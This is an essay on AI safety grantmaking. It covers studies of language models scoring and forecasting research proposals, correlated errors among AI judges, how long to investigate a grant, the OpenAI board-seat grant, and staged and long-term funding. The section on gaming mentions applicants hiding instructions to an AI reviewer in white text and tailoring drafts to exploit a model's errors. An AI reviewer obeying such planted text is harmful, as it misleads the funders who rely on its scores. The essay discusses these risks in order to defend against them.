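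*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) predicts that panels that can't trust a proposal's prose will rely more on preliminary data and track records. It cites a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical scores. Those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed out. A good track record therefore partly reflects earlier luck.

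### How well does AI agree with human reviewers?

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model. It scored each application ten times with differently worded instructions, and its average score correlated at 0.19 with a single human reviewer's score. Two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24.

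The model did much worse at matching members of the final panels, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. But the panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably made them agree more with each other. Gemma 3 is also an old model by now, and it saw only two sections of each application.

Even a weak AI score can help when a funder adds it to human ones. These correlations imply that the average of two human reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.62 with the consensus of all possible reviewers. Adding a third human would raise that to 0.70. Adding Gemma's score instead would raise it to 0.66, a little over half the gain, and take almost no time. To get this gain, the funder would first have to rescale Gemma's scores, which were bunched much more closely than the humans'. The combined score would better predict what reviewers think,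 which is only weakly related to what succeeds.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when based only on titles and summaries, and at 0.24 when based on the full text. Its scores may have reflected fashionable topics and methods more than the details of the plan.

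The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses AI to screen proposals. Two experts quickly check the proposals that the AI scores lowest, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak. If the AI overrates a bad proposal, the proposal still goes through an ordinary full review. Sandström and Thelwall describe the saving in reviews as small.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a more ambitious trial. AI agents analysed each proposal, then ranked the proposals through more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 past applications, the AI was about as good as the funder's generalist reviewers at picking out the projects the funder had eventually backed.

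Those reviewers had an advantage because they had helped draw up the shortlists from which the winners came. The AI may have had one too, since it searched for background material and funded projects leave traces online. The trial compared the AI with the funder's own decisions and didn't check how the projects turned out.

A large AI conference, AAAI-26, gave participants AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions, but found them too long and poor at separating serious problems from minor ones. The second weakness is significant for a funder, who mostly needs to know which problems matter.

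### Predicting which research will work

Matching expert opinion isn't enough if the experts are wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a study in which experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried the ideas out, the AI's advantage disappeared.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts and language models which of two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways to get around a model's safeguards, had performed better in published tests. On 45 pairs, the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time (22 pairs), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time (29 pairs). With so few pairs, the true gap could easily be smaller, but the same system got 77% on a full set of 1,585. Models without the training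 did no better than chance.

Those models are now outdated. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that GPT-5, also now outdated, scored 61.1% on a similar task, while a much smaller model trained on past results reached 77.1%. Both studies depended on thousands of past comparisons with a clear winner. AI safety has few such comparisons outside areas where researchers compete on the same benchmark, and nobody can train a model on the outcomes of projects whose value experts still dispute.

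Newer models need less help. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison used real outcomes, but on problems that could be scored quickly and clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model's efficiency roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, whereas a grantmaker has to judge whether a problem is worth solving.

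Kanke came closer to testing that judgement. Six recent models read seven new papers and proposed 415 small experiments, and other AI agents then tried to run all of them, including those the models had ranked last. The models forecast the results fairly well. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the base rate. Their rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment it had written first worked about as well. AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable, so the rankings were compared with AI opinion. Models acting as judges also favoured obvious follow-ups, which is a bad sign for funders who want unusual ideas.

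Somewhat older models did badly on broader questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism out of four 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no.

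*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the only one of these tests to use AI safety proposals, and it compares models with human opinion. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements, and the final set has 92 pairs of proposals on which they had strong views. Humans agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done barely better than chance. Anthropic has since released newer versions. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

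Models can also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine learning proposals that conference reviewers had already rated for soundness. Kanke describes the models as strongly biased toward approval. This bias is acceptable if a funder only wants a ranking, but a funder who asks an AI whether each proposal is good enough will approve too many.

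### Ten runs are not ten reviewers

A funder who averages the model's scores over many runs can reduce only the errors that change from run to run. Suppose the score for a proposal is the sum of the proposal's quality, a misjudgement that recurs on every run, and noise that changes from run to run, with variances of 1, 3 and 1. Averaging many runs would remove almost all of the noise but leave the misjudgement, which has three times the noise's variance.

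| Scores averaged | Reliability across runs of one model | Correlation with quality, one model | Correlation with quality, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The average of ten runs is barely more accurate than a single run, and even a million runs would leave the correlation at 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula still gives ten runs a reliability of 0.98, because it assumes independent errors. The gain was similarly small with real scores, where going from five Gemma scores per application to ten raised the correlation with the average human score only from 0.24 to 0.26.

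Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine AI judges a set of questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges they were worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5% of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such question in the whole set.

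*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that AI judges share training data and often belong to the same model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of their errors, so using better models doesn't solve the problem. In Sweden, too, the models' scores correlated more with each other (0.34) than with the experts' (0.22). If several AI safety funders screen with similar models, they could all wrongly reject the same project.

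Repeated runs are much more useful for finding mistakes, since only one run has to find a mistake for a person to check it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combined up to six AI reviews of a paper and found that each extra review increased the number of contradictions found, with the biggest gain from the second. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested six systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The systems had similar success rates but often caught different errors, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54.

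This kind of checking suits a short review. A grantmaker could ask two different systems whether the budget adds up, whether someone has already done the experiment and whether the cited papers support the plan. *SAGE* (2026) splits a grant review into 228 small judgements that a person can inspect. It warns that even a plausible overall score may rest on an arithmetic error.

### Gaming, secrecy and conflicts of interest

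Applicants will adapt to AI review. Someone who knows which model a fund uses can run twenty drafts through it and submit the one with the highest score, which will partly reflect how well that draft exploits the model's errors. Others may hide instructions to the AI in white text. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs to losing ideas and found that their system still judged well, but their test didn't involve anyone deliberately trying to beat it. A fund can expose most hidden text by converting applications to plain text, but it has no equally easy defence against drafts tailored to the model.

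Confidentiality limits which models a funder can use. The British councils let Thelwall and colleagues work only on a system without internet access, which is partly why the team used small models. AcademicJobs' *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals* reports that leading British funders let applicants use AI if they disclose it, but ban it in peer review. Stanford Impact Labs lets applicants opt out of AI review. In AI safety, a proposal may describe an unfixed weakness in a company's model, and pasting that proposal into the company's chatbot would send it to the company.

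The company that makes an AI reviewer may also have a stake in the decision. Thelwall and colleagues warn that developers' political priorities can influence commercial models. If a fund asked Claude to score a proposal to show that Anthropic's safety training doesn't work, the score could be too low even if Anthropic intended no bias. Claude's ranking of Manifund's past grants put a grant to the founder of Eleos AI, which has assessed the welfare of a Claude model, in the top eight. The grant may well deserve its place, but the ranking would be more convincing if other companies' models agreed. None of these studies tested for such bias. A funder could test for it in an afternoon by changing the company's name in a proposal and scoring it again.

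### What funders use AI for now

At Coefficient Giving, AI mostly gathers information and writes drafts. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a tool from the farm animal welfare team that researches a grant, drafts the write-up and prepares the grantmaker for the team lead's review. Another tool drafts rough cost-effectiveness estimates for an investigator to check. A biosecurity researcher reports working five to ten times faster. None of these examples comes from the AI safety team, and AI doesn't decide who gets money in any of them. Webster, whose job is to help staff use AI, warns that it can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text.

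The bigger changes are still plans. Webster predicted in May 2026 that within 12 months Coefficient would have AI agents with their own accounts, working like remote colleagues. Brooks's long-term vision is for AI to sort applications on grantmaking.ai and flag organisations that are running out of money. The clearest report of AI use in AI safety grant review is the complaint that many SFF recommenders relied on AI summaries.

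The grantmaking.ai round would be a good place to test AI review against later results. Someone could have several models score its public applications now, before the results are known. After the projects have run for a year, they could compare the models' scores and the reviewers' scores with the results.

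## How long should a funder spend on one grant?

AI systems can shorten the reading, but a grantmaker still has to decide when to stop asking questions and send the money. A simple model shows what this depends on. A grant is worth the quality of the chosen project, reduced by the value lost in each month of waiting:

value = (average + advantage × spread) × (1 − monthly loss)^months

The average and the spread (one standard deviation) describe the value of the proposed projects. The advantage is how many standard deviations the winners lie above that average. For a funder that backs one proposal in ten, the earlier estimate of the advantage was 0.78 with one reviewer and 1.15 with three.

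The other numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the average project is worth 1, the spread is also 1, and each month of waiting reduces a project's value by 5%. After three months, 0.95³, or about 86%, of the value remains. One reviewer who decides today gets 1 + 0.78 = 1.78. Three reviewers who decide in three months get 2.15 × 0.857 = 1.84, so waiting is slightly better. If the projects are more alike, with a spread of 0.5, choosing well matters less and deciding today is slightly better, at 1.39 compared with 1.35.

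This calculation overstates the benefit of slow review because it uses the reviewers' consensus as the measure of a project's true worth. If consensus correlates with later success at only about 0.3, the rough figure used earlier, the advantages fall to 0.24 and 0.34.

| Assumptions | One reviewer, today | Three reviewers, after three months | Three reviewers, after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus is true worth, spread 1 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 2.10 |
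| Consensus is true worth, spread 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Consensus predicts worth weakly, spread 1 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| Consensus predicts worth weakly, spread 2 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.64 |

A spread of 2 is plausible, since citations to NIH grants had a standard deviation about twice their mean. Even then, one reviewer today slightly beats three reviewers in three months. But three people can read a proposal in the same two weeks, and in all four cases that beats both alternatives. The model is therefore mostly an argument against leaving proposals waiting. It supports a three-month investigation only if the grantmaker learns something that three readers couldn't have told them in two weeks.

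### What does a month cost?

A loss of 5% a month is steep and compounds to 46% in a year. That rate would suit a funder who expects transformative AI in about 20 months and thinks a project's value is proportional to the time left. With two years left, a three-month wait loses 12.5% of the project's value, and the quick and slow decisions in the last row of the table are almost equal. With twenty years left, the wait loses about 1%, and the slow decision is clearly better, at 1.66 to 1.48.

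Two grantmakers can agree about an applicant and still disagree about how long to investigate, because they plan for different AI timelines. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans only for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. It would make sense for the first team to decide faster than the others.

The blog post *we need unhobbled donors* argues that delay does a lot of harm. Its author works on AI safety policy and communications, and reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. If projects lost 5% of their value each month, they would lose 14 to 26% over that wait. The post doesn't estimate the loss, and its author is less confident about the size of the effect than about its direction. Several of its reasons are also stronger for advocacy than for research. For example, a campaign can't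 influence an election if its money arrives afterwards, but a study of how models deceive their users is usually still worth having a month later.

The harm from delay also varies between applicants, and often comes all at once. If a researcher has a job offer that expires on Friday, a decision on Thursday may be soon enough, but one on Monday may be too late. An established group with a year's money in the bank loses very little while it waits for a renewal decision, unless it is putting off hiring. A funder could ask every applicant on the first form what will happen if the decision takes three months, and sort the queue by the answers. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so the funder should ask for a date and an explanation.

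### Large grants and small ones

Staff time has a cost too. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct $30 million or more in the first year, which comes to about $600,000 per working week. If that money would otherwise wait a year and lose 46% of its value, a week of that person's time is worth about $280,000 in grants. An extra week of investigation is therefore worthwhile if it makes a $10 million grant 3% better. It can't be worthwhile for a $50,000 grant, because the week costs more than five times as much as the grant.

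This probably overstates the cost of a week, because a busy grantmaker will drop the least promising grants first. Hazell also spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos, some of which could presumably wait. But even if a week is worth only $50,000, small grants deserve hours of attention and large ones can justify weeks.

How long a funder should spend on a grant depends on how much it still has to learn, as well as on the grant's size. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years and is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four. But Coefficient's staff had already watched Epoch work for years, so another month of interviews might have taught them little. A $2 million grant to strangers could easily deserve more investigation than that renewal did.

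### Mistakes that can't be undone

So far, we have assumed that no project does harm. Some do, and accounting for them can reverse the answer. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of doing harm of size H. A three-month investigation would catch four out of five harmful projects, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 14%.

Fund today: 0.95 − 0.05 × H

Investigate first: 0.81 − 0.01 × H

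If the harm H is zero, so that a bad project only wastes its grant, funding today is clearly better. The two options are equally good when the harm is between three and four times the benefit. If the harm is ten times the benefit, investigating is better, at 0.71 compared with 0.45 for funding today.

Few research projects could do that much damage, but some AI safety projects might, for example by publishing a technique that makes dangerous models easier to build. To catch them without investigating every project for three months, a funder can ask one technically competent outsider to spend a day looking only at possible harms, and start a full investigation only if that person is worried.

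A funder can sometimes limit a mistake after making it. Grantmakers may make the second half of a grant depend on milestones, as Hazell describes, so a failing project wastes only half the money. This limits harm much less than it limits waste, because cancelling the second payment doesn't withdraw a published paper or remove the credibility that the first payment gave an organisation.

### The OpenAI board seat

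The best-known dispute over such a grant concerns OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended giving the young nonprofit $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member.

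On a favourable reading, the grant was a sensible bet. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. A seat on its board offered a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI already had about a billion dollars in pledges, so it would almost certainly have gone ahead without the grant.

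Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised the grant within weeks. He argued that $30 million was so little to OpenAI that its main gain must have been an endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so later donors might take it as a sign of where to give. When a commenter suggested that the cash might have mattered to OpenAI, Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because the grant would then have helped to scale up an organisation he thought was increasing the risk.

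Other commenters objected that he had assumed the worst. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Another suggested that the three years might be a trial of the partnership.

Nine years later, a commenter under Muehlhauser's post, Ebenezer Dukakis, called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong. OpenAI became one of the companies whose models worry safety researchers most, but judging the grant requires knowing how OpenAI would have developed without it and without Karnofsky on the board. Outsiders can't judge that, because board discussions are private.

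Another month of conversations with the same people would probably not have changed Open Philanthropy's decision to fund OpenAI. It had already visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations, and its own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Asking someone like Hoffman to spend a week arguing against the grant might have been more useful.

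Open Philanthropy also planned an informal review every year and a deeper one before any renewal. It could have stopped the payments after a review, but it couldn't have withdrawn the endorsement, which was what Hoffman objected to. When the main effect of a grant is to give somebody standing or power, a funder should do its hardest thinking before the first payment.

### Should the standard come down?

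Most grants carry much less risk than that one. In a comment on Muehlhauser's 2026 post, Buhl asked why Coefficient was hiring more grantmakers instead of lowering its standard of investigation. Buhl had the impression that its staff spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views about each grant. Hazell, who had left Coefficient by then, replied that funders already seemed to be asking for less rigour than a year before, but warned that he might not have the full picture.

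Scott Alexander raised the same issue when he asked about the quick judgements of part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Muehlhauser said that Coefficient was happy to fund many of SFF's grantees generously, but he knew specific things about some of the others that made him pessimistic.

If he is right, the part-timers lack certain facts that more time might not supply. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF why it hasn't given an organisation more. Coefficient could say in a short private message whether it has doubts about the organisation or simply hasn't got round to it. Some of this information must be confidential, but asking SFF to call before funding a particular organisation would reveal very little.

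Alexander's examples are also weaker evidence for quick review than they seem. Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five organisations he named, mostly within the past year. An evaluator who backs them after a brief look relies partly on earlier, slower investigations. Quick judgements may work well for organisations like these but badly for an applicant nobody has examined.

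Buhl guessed that Coefficient would rather spend its staff time finding founders than process more applications at a lower standard. Muehlhauser says Coefficient is doing roughly that, with strong success so far. Aaron Scher, another commenter, hadn't seen evidence that would justify much confidence in this approach, and suspected that it is very hard. His doubt is reasonable, because shorter investigations help only if the funder uses the saved hours well, and Coefficient has published examples of its successes in finding founders but not how often it succeeds.

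A funder can save some time without learning less about the applicant. Hazell says that a grant that seems obvious to someone who has spent months on a subject may not seem obvious to the senior people who approve it, and that explaining it to them is a big part of the job. Coefficient presumably had less explaining to do after it cut its approval to one extra signature. This seems a much safer way to save time than skipping the calls to former colleagues, though it also removes people who might have noticed a mistake.

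### A small grant first

A funder that can't decide whether a project is good can pay for a small part of it and look again. Suppose it has $1 million, each project costs $500,000, and one project in five will succeed, but nobody can tell which. If it funds two projects in full, it can expect 0.4 successes. It could instead give six projects $100,000 each, then give the best one the remaining $400,000.

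If the early results reveal perfectly which projects will work, the staged plan succeeds whenever at least one of the six is good, which has a 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, chance of happening. If the early results have no predictive value, the chance is only 20%, half what the funder would get by paying for two projects outright. The staged plan is therefore better only if the first stage raises the chosen project's chance of success from 20% to more than 40%. If the team then sits idle for three months waiting for the second decision, that chance has to exceed about 47%.

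Paying a grant in stages doubles the number of decisions for projects that continue, so renewals have to be quick. Muehlhauser says some organisations Coefficient would like to expand are waiting because nobody has time to investigate them. A funder with a long queue would do better to set a milestone in advance and pay automatically when the team reaches it.

Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive on one encouraging case, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2019 it was a student side project, and its first grant was $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient chose this example because it went well, and it doesn't say how many other student projects got a similar sum and failed. But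 twenty such failures would cost $5 million, which is not much for a funder that spends a billion dollars a year.

*we need unhobbled donors* proposes dividing the stages between funders, with individual donors paying for new projects and large funders expanding the ones that work. It suggests that large funders pay a rebate to whoever funded a project first, so that small donors can reuse their money. This would also reward small donors for guessing what Coefficient likes, which is a poor way to get the variety of opinion the post calls for.

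### Eight teams and six months

Laude Institute, which funds computer science research, ran a more formal version in 2026. Its Moonshots competition, on using AI for science, health care, job training and public debate, drew 125 proposals from more than 600 researchers. In April, eight teams each won $250,000 and six months to compete for at least one $10 million laboratory. According to Laude Institute's *Moonshots* page, each team had to deliver a vision paper, a benchmark and prize that others could build on, a working open-source prototype, and a plan for a laboratory lasting three to five years.

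According to Center for Edge Medicine (2026), one of the winners, the eight teams presented their work in San Francisco in October, and four won laboratories. Another winner, a team from Cornell University, wants to build tools that let communities check whether AI systems in their discussions behave as promised. *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026) says the team spent the six months building prototypes, holding workshops and interviewing likely users.

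The eight seed grants cost $2 million, or 5% of the $40 million that Laude then awarded. They let the judges look at working prototypes instead of plans. Laude also paid the finalists for the months they spent competing, whereas most funders don't pay applicants for their time. Six months is a long time, but the teams were doing research throughout, so they lost much less time than if they had been waiting for a decision.

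It is too early to know whether the four winning laboratories will produce better work than the four losing finalists would have. The second stage also wasn't very selective, since half the finalists won. Laude did most of the choosing in the first round, when it narrowed 125 proposals to eight and the judges had only the written proposals to assess.

The choice of judges has drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman counted 13 academics on the selection committee who were likely to have applied for funding. Eight of them were on teams that won money in the first round, including one who was on two teams. The programme received $17.25 million of public money. Even if judges leave the room for their own proposals, the people who remain are judging a colleague. Funding in stages makes this worse if the same committee decides both rounds, because it will be reviewing its own choices. A safety funder could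 copy the staged design but use different judges for the second round.

Coefficient calls its $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute an initial grant, so it is also a first stage of a kind. But it is as large as Laude's final prize, and it came after 12 days.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

A weakness of staged funding is that the most ambitious research may have nothing to show after six months. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the opposite approach in *Incentives and Creativity*, which Wang rates highly. It appeared as a working paper in 2009, two years before the published version.

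In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. This was a big risk, because the NIH would have stopped his funding if he hadn't had strong results in time. In 1984 the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

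The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tries to remove that risk. It chooses people rather than projects, appoints them for five years, and typically renews them at least once. Researchers up for renewal submit their five best papers and a short plan, and the review takes six weeks. The first review is fairly lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding while looking for other support. The usual NIH grant lasted three to five years, tied the researcher to a specific project, and had a much less lenient renewal review.

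Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI's researchers with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group and tracked each group's output over time. HHMI's researchers published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also took up newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

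They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier research. But total output rose by 39%, so the share of these poorly cited papers hardly changed. The rise in top papers is more impressive because it was much larger than the rise in output.

The 96% probably isn't all due to tolerance of failure. HHMI didn't appoint people at random, and its appointments also bring more money and prestige. Prestige alone can attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations, but their data limited how far they could. HHMI also chose from scientists who were already outstanding, so the study is weak evidence about giving five years of freedom to an unknown applicant.

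Long grants appeal to a hurried funder partly because they need fewer decisions. A five-year grant takes one investigation by the funder and one application from the researcher, while five annual grants take five of each. Coefficient has moved some way in this direction, giving Redwood Research two years of funding and Epoch AI three.

Short timelines make it harder to copy HHMI in full. In Manso's theory, which underlies the study, a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success. If transformative AI is two years away, there may not be enough time for the long-term reward. A funder could still promise not to judge the first year by its results, and use the first review to ask whether the team tried something worthwhile and learned from it.

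Funders should let the length of a grant depend on how well they know the applicant. A small first grant is a cheap way to find out whether an unknown applicant can do the work, and six months is often long enough. Once a team has proved its competence, cutting it off because its first idea failed would encourage others to propose less risky ideas. HHMI's two years of closing funding would be generous for a small AI safety fund, but even six months of guaranteed pay would let a researcher take on a risky project without worrying about rent.
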